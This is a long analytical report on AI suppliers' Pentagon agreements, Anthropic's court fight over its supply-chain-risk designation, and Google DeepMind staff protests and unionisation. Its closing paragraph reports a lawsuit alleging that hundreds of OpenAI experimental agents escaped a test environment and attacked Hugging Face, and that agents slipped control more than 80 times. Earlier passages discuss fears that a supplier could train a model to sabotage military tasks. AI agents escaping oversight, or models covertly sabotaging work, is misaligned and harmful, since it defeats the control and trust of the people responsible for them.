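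Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". The first reason would disappear if Claude became reliable enough, and the second if Congress updated the law. Anthropic was therefore not refusing these uses permanently, which makes its position milder than Google's in 2018.

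Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

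### Two courts and two answers

In 2010, Congress created one of the powers that Hegseth used, because it worried about attacks on military computer systems. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

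In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the 2010 statute. The strongest evidence was the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon could still buy AI from any supplier.

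The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital technology during a war.

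On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing certain national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk.

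That is the latest ruling, and it allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and could in principle train one to fail at certain military tasks, so the Pentagon's fear is not absurd. But Google and OpenAI could do the same with their models, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Only the lack of trust after a public quarrel set Anthropic apart. The appeals court thought this was for the defence secretary to judge. Lin's view of his motives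 is more convincing, because the Pentagon kept negotiating with a company it had called an unacceptable threat.

The dispute has also shown other suppliers how much a refusal can cost. By turning down the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic risked a contract worth at most $200 million over two years. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the government's measures together would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's value. Trump's June 2026 security memorandum added to the pressure. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that it directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies.

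### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the hasty deal was a mistake and had made OpenAI look "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. The two sides added language on surveillance to the agreement on 2 March.

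OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract terms it quotes are weaker. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bar using it "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

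"Will not" creates a duty, but the condition may mean that it covers very little. Warren (2026), a letter from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth, points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. That leaves department policy. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require human control of each attack. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an officer exercises that judgement by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. If that argument held, the clause wouldn't forbid a weapon that then chose its own targets.

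The Pentagon can also change its policy. OpenAI says a later change wouldn't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. The published wording supports it only in part. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control has no date and would ordinarily be read as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time. This matters because Trump's June memorandum ordered a revision of the directive by September.

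OpenAI did better on surveillance. Under the March amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepted that this covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, so OpenAI seems to have obtained a limit stricter than the law. But because of the word "intentionally", the limit doesn't cover information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else.

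OpenAI also relies on technical protections. The Pentagon reaches OpenAI's models through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters on them, and staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. A drone does need an onboard model if it has to work while an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could choose 50 targets and send the list to 50 drones with simple guidance software, without a human deciding on each attack.

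It is also disputed whether OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same number. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

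OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon now supports it, so it may well be true. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the correct document. Its lawyer promised to do so but gave no date. In the classified agreement signed three weeks later, the section with the same heading is completely blacked out.

### The words of Google's agreement

Google signed its agreement in April 2026. The Pentagon has confirmed that Google is one of its suppliers on classified networks. The contract is not public, so any reading of its terms depends on the accuracy of a single news report.

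According to the report, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement adds that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States "without appropriate human oversight and control".

The phrase "is not intended for" describes what the two sides have in mind but creates no duty. If a manufacturer says that a chair isn't intended for standing on, a buyer who stands on it doesn't break a contract.

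"Should not be used for" comes closer to a rule, but lawyers normally create a duty with "shall not" or "must not" and keep "should" for advice. OpenAI's contract uses "will not" on weapons and "shall not" on surveillance, so the same customer had agreed to stronger wording two months earlier. A court could still treat "should not" as binding if the rest of the contract supported that reading.

The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" would weaken even a firm prohibition, because it permits autonomous weapons and mass surveillance under suitable supervision. This exception makes some sense for weapons, since a weapon under enough human control is no longer autonomous. It makes much less sense for surveillance, because people who object to the government tracking millions of citizens usually object to the tracking itself, even if a human supervises it. The reported wording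 also doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. In practice the Pentagon would decide, because only it can see how it uses the models.

Two other reported terms have a clearer legal effect, and both favour the Pentagon. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations. This makes "should not" harder to read as a duty, because Google couldn't use the phrase to stop a lawful operation. Google must also help to change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, which is the firmest duty in the reported text.

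Google could do little even if the government plainly breached the contract. Courts that hear contract claims against the US government can generally award money but can't order the government to stop, and Google would lose no money if an officer misused Gemini.

The table compares the reported terms with the other texts.

| Text | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Does it create a duty? | Evidence |
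|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agreement | "should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The same words | Probably not | One news report |
| OpenAI's agreement | "will not" independently direct them where law or policy "requires human control" | "shall not be intentionally used" for it | Yes, but the weapons duty may cover very little | Extracts published by OpenAI |
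| Anthropic's two limits | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, for customers who agreed to its usage policy | Court findings |
| Directive 3000.09 | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Outside its subject | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | Published text |

Google's phrase about oversight resembles the Pentagon's own directive, so the Pentagon gave up very little by accepting it. "Control" is arguably stricter than "judgment", but "appropriate" leaves the same decision to the same people. Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon more, because they ruled out uses that the directive permits.

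### Why a supplier can't see what happens

Anthropic's case shows how little a supplier may know once its model is on a classified network. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and then has no role in running it. The government keeps the prompts that officers type and the answers they get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything.

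Even with a technical connection, the prompts may be secret, so only employees with the right clearance could read them, and they couldn't freely tell their managers, the board or a journalist what they had read. OpenAI has its own filters and cleared staff, which should let somebody at the company notice misuse, but the public has no way to check whether they did.

A prompt may not show how the answer will be used either. An officer might ask a model to rank 20 vehicles by how likely each is to carry a senior commander. The ranking could go unused in a report, or it could determine which vehicle a missile hits.

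This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, because Anthropic couldn't sabotage a model during an operation without being able to reach it. The government dropped that accusation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the lack of access also means the Pentagon could have broken both of Anthropic's limits without Anthropic finding out.

The Pentagon fought hard to remove two limits that it could have ignored in secret. One possible explanation is that officials don't like to breach a signed contract, because their own lawyers may object and a whistleblower may tell the press. If so, a clear prohibition has some force even when the supplier can't observe a breach. The other explanation is that Hegseth cared less about the two uses than about showing that no supplier could dictate terms. Lin's finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic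 supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

### The eight companies of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies. Warren lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. The Pentagon said the agreements cover "lawful operational use" but disclosed almost nothing else about their terms. Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts and whether they were identical. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. If they have, the extracts OpenAI published may be out of date.

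The companies arrived at this point from very different positions.

OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones. Just over two years after ending the complete ban, it reached an agreement for classified networks.

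Meta's policy for its Llama models also banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and in 2025 it began working with Anduril on headsets for soldiers. Meta is not one of the eight, but anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers. Meta is therefore no more able than Anthropic to see what an army does with its model, and it gave up that ability for every customer.

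Microsoft never promised to avoid military work. Brad Smith, its president, wrote in 2018 that the company would keep selling technology to the armed forces and would try to influence how they used it. In 2019 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected a staff protest against a contract to supply headsets to the army. He argued that Microsoft shouldn't withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them.

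Amazon took a similar view. It had run cloud computing for the CIA since 2013, and in 2018 its founder, Jeff Bezos, warned that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Amazon's best-known limit on government customers came in 2020, when it stopped the police from using its facial recognition software.

The list of 1 May includes a company that once excluded all military work, one that excluded weapons, and two that excluded neither. Their earlier promises made no visible difference to whether they ended up on it. Anthropic, which held out, had a usage policy that already allowed offensive cyber operations. Its two remaining limits were in terms that its government customers had accepted, so the Pentagon had to ask it to give them up, whereas Google had deleted its weapons clause without needing anyone's consent.

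### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Even people who dislike the administration should take this argument seriously. Voters can't remove chief executives, and if Amodei can forbid a military use because he thinks it wrong, another executive could forbid the defence of an ally because he has investments in the country attacking it.

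Some critics of military AI agree. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that it was "a worrying development" for corporations to make decisions in war that are the state's responsibility. She was referring to decisions about safeguards as well as recommendations about targets.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects on practical grounds to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure of having the technology when they need it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No army could accept that during an attack. Having several suppliers with different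 rules would make things worse, since officers would have to remember which model they could use for what.

The reply begins with surveillance that was legal but used to be impractical. Suppose the Pentagon buys the location records of a million Americans' phones, and an analyst needs two hours to work out from them where one person sleeps, works and worships. Doing this for everyone would take two million hours, or 1,000 analysts working for a year. The amount of work protected most people, whatever the law allowed. If a model can do the same work for five cents a person, the whole job costs $50,000, and that protection disappears without any change in the law.

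In a case like this, "any lawful use" means that the Pentagon may do whatever Congress hasn't yet forbidden. Congress may eventually set limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026. But a committee vote isn't a law, and the Pentagon can use a new model as soon as it has tested it. In the meantime, executive branch lawyers mostly decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the question may never reach a court.

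Suppliers also know things about their products that the customer doesn't. A company that makes parachutes can state the heaviest load they will carry without being accused of trying to control the air force. Amodei defended Anthropic's limits in a similar way, saying they came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave". This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic objected that Claude might make mistakes, but less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information than the user intended, but its main objection to surveillance would apply even more strongly to a model that tracked people perfectly.

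Much of the dispute is about whether refusing to sell amounts to a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. A supplier that could switch off a model during a battle would have that power, and the Pentagon is right to reject it. But a supplier that states before signing which uses it won't support has no veto, as long as the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the eight agreements of 1 May show that he did.

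If every capable supplier refused the same use, together they would have a veto over it. That might justify a law compelling them to supply, which Congress could debate in public. But treating one company as a saboteur is unjustified while its competitors are ready to sell.

The democratic argument also requires voters and their representatives to know what the military has agreed to, because otherwise they can't decide how it uses AI. The Pentagon hasn't accepted this. When Warren wrote to Hegseth in July, two months after the announcement, members of Congress still had no details of the contracts beyond the words "lawful operational use".

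## Staff pressure: why it worked in 2018 and not in 2026

In 2018, Google staff took about three months to get the company out of Project Maven. Some employees spent two months trying to stop Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Their campaigns won the support of at least one top executive but had no visible effect on the contract.

| Date | Who | What they asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
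| May 2024 | About 200 DeepMind employees | An end to military access to DeepMind's technology | Google later deleted its exclusions |
| February 2026 | About 250 DeepMind and Google Research staff, writing to Jeff Dean | Limits like Anthropic's | Dean backed Anthropic in court, but Google signed |
| April 2026 | More than 600 Google employees, writing to Sundar Pichai | No classified AI work | Google signed |
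| May 2026 | Union members at DeepMind in London | Union recognition, and an end to Israeli and US military use | Google declined, and staff expect a ballot |

### The letters and Google's replies

*Time* magazine reported on the 2024 letter that August. The signatories, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, objected to Google's reported sales of DeepMind's technology to armed forces. They also wanted a new body to prevent such sales. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. In February 2025, Google deleted both exclusions from its principles.

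Most of what is known about the February 2026 petition comes from Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who organised it. He wanted the campaign to succeed, and the managers he describes may remember events differently.

In January, after federal agents had killed two people, Turner began opposing Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security. He shifted his focus to the Pentagon in late February, when it gave Anthropic its ultimatum. He urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 of them reacted with a heart. He wrote to those people privately because he understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels. About 250 people signed his petition to Dean, then Google's chief scientist, within a day or two. The petition sought protection only for Americans, to match Anthropic's limits, and Turner later regretted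 asking for so little.

In March Dean and other researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Google did not file one of its own, though Microsoft did. The *New York Times* then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because they remembered Maven and partly because of the brief. So staff did affect the negotiations for a while, and the 2018 protest still made some officials trust Google less.

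According to Turner, senior managers kept telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He sent them a memo explaining why he expected Google to give in. News of the letter to Pichai and of the agreement came out on the same day, 27 April. Turner heard about the agreement at 11:45 that night from a group chat.

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that a week later the letter had about a thousand signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that another internal memo discussed military partnerships without acknowledging the new contract, and that many colleagues still didn't know about the contract.

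Turner says managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model without holding a copy of it. That arrangement usually lets the supplier check the requests. Turner guesses that Google installs its servers inside the government's isolated system, which would make the phrase accurate but not very reassuring.

### Turner's proposed framework

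Turner expected that if Dean pressed Pichai, Pichai would ask what would satisfy him. A vague answer would probably lead to a vague contract, so Turner used his holiday to write a 25-page framework with contract language and a procedure for enforcing it. He revised the framework after experts in military and surveillance law commented on it.

The contract language would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people not individually under suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence. Audits would have checked compliance without exposing military secrets.

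Inside Google, a review body would have advised on such contracts:

- The chief scientist would choose its members. Google Cloud, which sells the contracts, would have two of the seven seats.
- Members would step aside only from their own deals, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days.
- Its advice to the chief scientist and Pichai would be private, and lawyers' confidentiality would protect its discussions.
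- If Google overruled the body, a yearly report to all AI staff would have to disclose this.
- Google could dissolve it only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches that the body had found and Google had not fixed.

Turner also included terms he expected to give up in negotiation, such as a right for the body to appeal to Alphabet's board.

The body was meant to make overruling it embarrassing, but it could not have blocked the Pentagon contract. Google also could not have dissolved it as quietly as it had deleted the weapons clause. The framework would have given employees better information but no new power. An annual report might appear many months after a contract was signed, and employees who read it would then have to put pressure on Google themselves.

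The plan also depended heavily on Dean. Turner thought Google could withstand losing 100 research engineers but not a leader of the Gemini project, and that it could break up a larger group of senior staff by offering some of them retention bonuses. The arithmetic supports him. If a threat to resign works only when all five people hold firm, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the threat survives only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a plan that relies on one person fails if that person says no. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, and Dean did not take up the idea. Dean left Google in August, so even if he had agreed, the body would soon have needed someone else to appoint its members.

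On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. By Turner's account, they didn't reply at first, and then one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. He never received an assessment, and Google signed before the end of April.

Turner concedes the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and might earlier have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic. He says Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, independently reached the same view of Hassabis's "seat at the table" in the essay *Trust is not Governance*.

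### Three resignations

Turner left in June. He wrote that he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass" and was apparently due to work his notice until August.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October. She worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and had come to see such projects as "building the nice face of the devil", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She first objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She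 says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", under a rule against "aggressive language".

The Pentagon contract finally led a Google DeepMind engineer to resign. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the news, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm.

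Liguori also published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred staff for life from disparaging the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that other staff were challenging the clause and that Google would ease it for new recruits. According to Breese, an executive told UK staff that week that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving.

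This is the clearest concession that DeepMind staff won in 2026. It came within about three weeks of a resignation that drew wide press coverage, and Google gave up very little by making it. The concession does not limit military work, though it should make it easier for the next person who leaves to explain why. Google could withdraw the concession until it amends the contracts.

### Explanations for the different outcome

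Google had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018, and more than 4,000 of them, nearly 5%, signed the Maven letter. Alphabet now employs about 190,000 people, so a thousand signatures come to about 0.5%. The company's growth explains only part of this drop, because the number of signatures also fell by about three-quarters.

The weaker job market is a better explanation for that, because people worried about losing their jobs have an obvious reason not to sign a letter attacking their employer's new contract. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for the loss of influence, and said companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff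 protections* (2026). That was more than four times as many signatures as the Pentagon letter had in early May, although the petition's organisers may have had longer to collect them.

This fits DeepMind's researchers less well. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an account sympathetic to the union, reports employees saying that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving. If they are right, its researchers still have a good deal of bargaining power, but few have threatened to leave.

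Google has also made it harder to organise. Laura Nolan said the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Turner's private messages and Liguori's deleted posts also support this explanation. Still, the layoff petition shows that a campaign can reach thousands of Google employees if they care enough about the subject. Secrecy may have mattered more than the closed forums. In 2018 staff opposed an existing contract and had a few months to influence the decision on its renewal. In 2026 many staff learned about the negotiations only after Google had signed.

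Some staff have probably changed their minds about military work, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the case for arming democracies easier to see. A few Google employees were disappointed when the company withdrew from the drone-swarm contest. But there appears to be no poll of Google staff from 2018 or 2026, and the letters don't suggest a big change among the people who build the models. Turner's 250 signatories would be about 4% of DeepMind if they all worked there. The true share is lower because some worked for Google Research, but he found all 250 in a day or two.

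OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off the Pentagon's classified networks. That also gave Google a convenient argument for signing, but it had the same argument in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were openly willing to work for the Pentagon, and it still left Maven.

Refusing, however, had become much riskier. Google's cloud chief told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth only $9 million, and the Pentagon didn't punish the company for leaving. By the time Google signed in 2026, the government had retaliated against Anthropic for refusing. Turner pointed out in a memo to managers that Google held many government contracts and was fighting the Justice Department over its alleged monopolies. Any executive who compared the two cases would have seen that annoying employees was now less risky than refusing the government.

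No public document shows that Google signed out of fear, however, and fear can't explain everything. Google deleted its weapons clause and accepted a Pentagon award in 2025, before the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI faced the same threat and still obtained firmer wording than Google did. The simplest explanation for both facts is that Google's leaders wanted the work. In 2018 the protesters were pushing managers who had their own doubts about military contracts. By 2026 Google's leaders had publicly argued for helping democracies with national security, and staff would have had to make them reverse a policy they believed in. The threat of retaliation gave the leaders another reason not to listen.

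### The union vote at DeepMind

In early May 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would give the union the right to negotiate for staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described the plan as a bid for the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Only union members' votes were counted, so the 98% doesn't measure opinion in the rest of the London office.

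On 5 May staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The Communication Workers Union said staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists two further demands, a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body. Google declined the request but agreed to talks through Acas, the British public body that mediates employment disputes.

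On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would soon vote in a ballot covering about 1,200 people. Managers first told staff that unions were undemocratic. They now argue that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies people work on.

Google is largely right about what the law guarantees. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide to compulsory recognition, a union can win the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the unions' request in the same terms. The two unions' earlier drive at Google UK fitted that list better, since Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* based it on the 2023 layoffs, reorganisations and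 pay. But an employer can agree to bargain over more than the legal minimum, and British law allows collective agreements to cover the allocation of work. Google could therefore negotiate a right for staff to refuse military projects if it chose to, or if staff had enough power to force it to.

Union recognition has recently become easier to win. For applications from 30 October 2026, a union needs 10% of the staff concerned as members, which at DeepMind would be about 120 people. If there is a ballot, it needs a majority of those who vote. Previously, the yes votes also had to come from at least 40% of all the staff concerned. If 700 of the 1,200 staff voted, 351 yes votes would now be enough, compared with 480 under the old rule. Organisers hope more than half will vote, because Google could more easily dismiss the demands of a union that few people had voted for.

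If the unions lose a statutory ballot, they also can't apply again for the same group for three years. That delay could matter, because DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they wanted to organise before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable too. The process can be slow. The Communication Workers Union applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected the application more than a year later.

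Another union, Prospect, can now recruit in Google's UK offices, including its London base at King's Cross. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions the right to enter workplaces. This access does not mean that Google has recognised Prospect, but staff can now hear from a union in the building instead of relying on channels that Google controls.

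### What a union could do that a petition can't

Pichai could ignore the April letter without breaking any law. If a union wins statutory recognition and the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the Central Arbitration Committee can impose a procedure that a court will enforce. Google would then have to meet the union and consider its proposals, but not accept them. A recognised union can also demand information it needs for bargaining, but the law exempts information whose disclosure would harm national security, so the union probably couldn't use this right to see the Pentagon contract.

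A right to refuse work would be more useful to an individual employee. A British engineer who refuses a reasonable instruction because she objects to the customer can usually be dismissed. Collective agreements in Britain don't normally bind the union and the employer, but their terms can become part of each person's employment contract. If a right of refusal became part of her contract this way and Google dismissed her for using it, she could sue Google herself. Google could still give the work to someone else, but if enough people refused, it might struggle to find anyone able to do it.

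British law also protects employees from dismissal for joining a union or taking part in a lawful strike. When the unions collected names at Google UK, Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* told staff that the law protected them and that Google would not learn who had signed, whereas signing an open letter to the chief executive reveals their names to the company.

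Liguori has suggested that AI companies could not withstand a strike, because their models need constant attention. But strikers in Britain have legal protection only if their dispute is mainly about their own employment. A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract could easily fail that test. A strike for the right to refuse military work would have a better chance of passing, so this more modest-sounding demand may give staff more power.

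American law offers less help. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union, and requires an employer to bargain with a union that has majority support. But the Act excludes managers, and employers generally don't have to bargain over basic business decisions such as which customers to serve. It also gives weaker protection to protests about what a customer does with a product than to protests about the protesters' own working conditions. A California employer can normally fire an engineer for refusing to work on a military project. The Alphabet Workers Union has had members at Google since 2021, but it has no general right to bargain for the company's engineers.

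Even if the unions win the London vote and negotiate a strong right of refusal, the agreement would cover only about 1,200 people, and Google could move the military work to its staff in California.

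## Law, investors and outside scoring: who can hold a company to its word

Employees can withhold their work if Google ignores its principles. People outside the company have to rely on the law, a shareholder vote or bad publicity. No American law requires a company to follow its AI principles simply because it adopted them, so most legal claims would have to argue that the company deceived someone by publishing them.

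| Route | Who can act | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to stop, then fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | A court order and repayment; prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 per violation |
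| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors who traded the shares | Fines for the SEC, damages for investors |
| Shareholder proposal | Anyone who has held a small amount of voting stock for long enough | A request that the board can usually ignore |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Public scoring | Anyone | Publicity |

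### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive.

In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser with cookies after telling them it would not. The FTC could seek a fine because Google had agreed in 2011, in a case about its social network Buzz, not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The claim was also easy to test, since anyone with Safari could look for the cookies.

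A promise about weapons would be harder to enforce. Google could first argue that it was "puffery", the legal term for claims too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". That would probably work for "Be socially beneficial", but not for a list of applications that Google "will not pursue". Google could then argue that the promise wasn't material. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to consumers, but Google might rebut this by showing that few people consider what a company's cloud division sells to armies when they choose an email service.

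Changing a promise isn't normally deceptive either, provided the company kept it until then. But in 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading products, for applying a looser privacy policy to data that customers had handed over under a stricter one. Google's users don't appear to have given anything in return for the weapons clause. EPIC, a privacy group whose complaint had led to the Buzz case, urged Google in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) to honour its earlier commitments but didn't allege that dropping them broke any law.

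California law has gone further in regulating what companies say about their ethics. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over public statements that workers in its suppliers' factories were well treated. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, even in letters and press releases, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. In 2004 voters restricted private suits of this kind to people who had lost money or property, so an activist in Kasky's position could no longer sue.

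California's attorney general can still sue, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint calls those assurances misleading because OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

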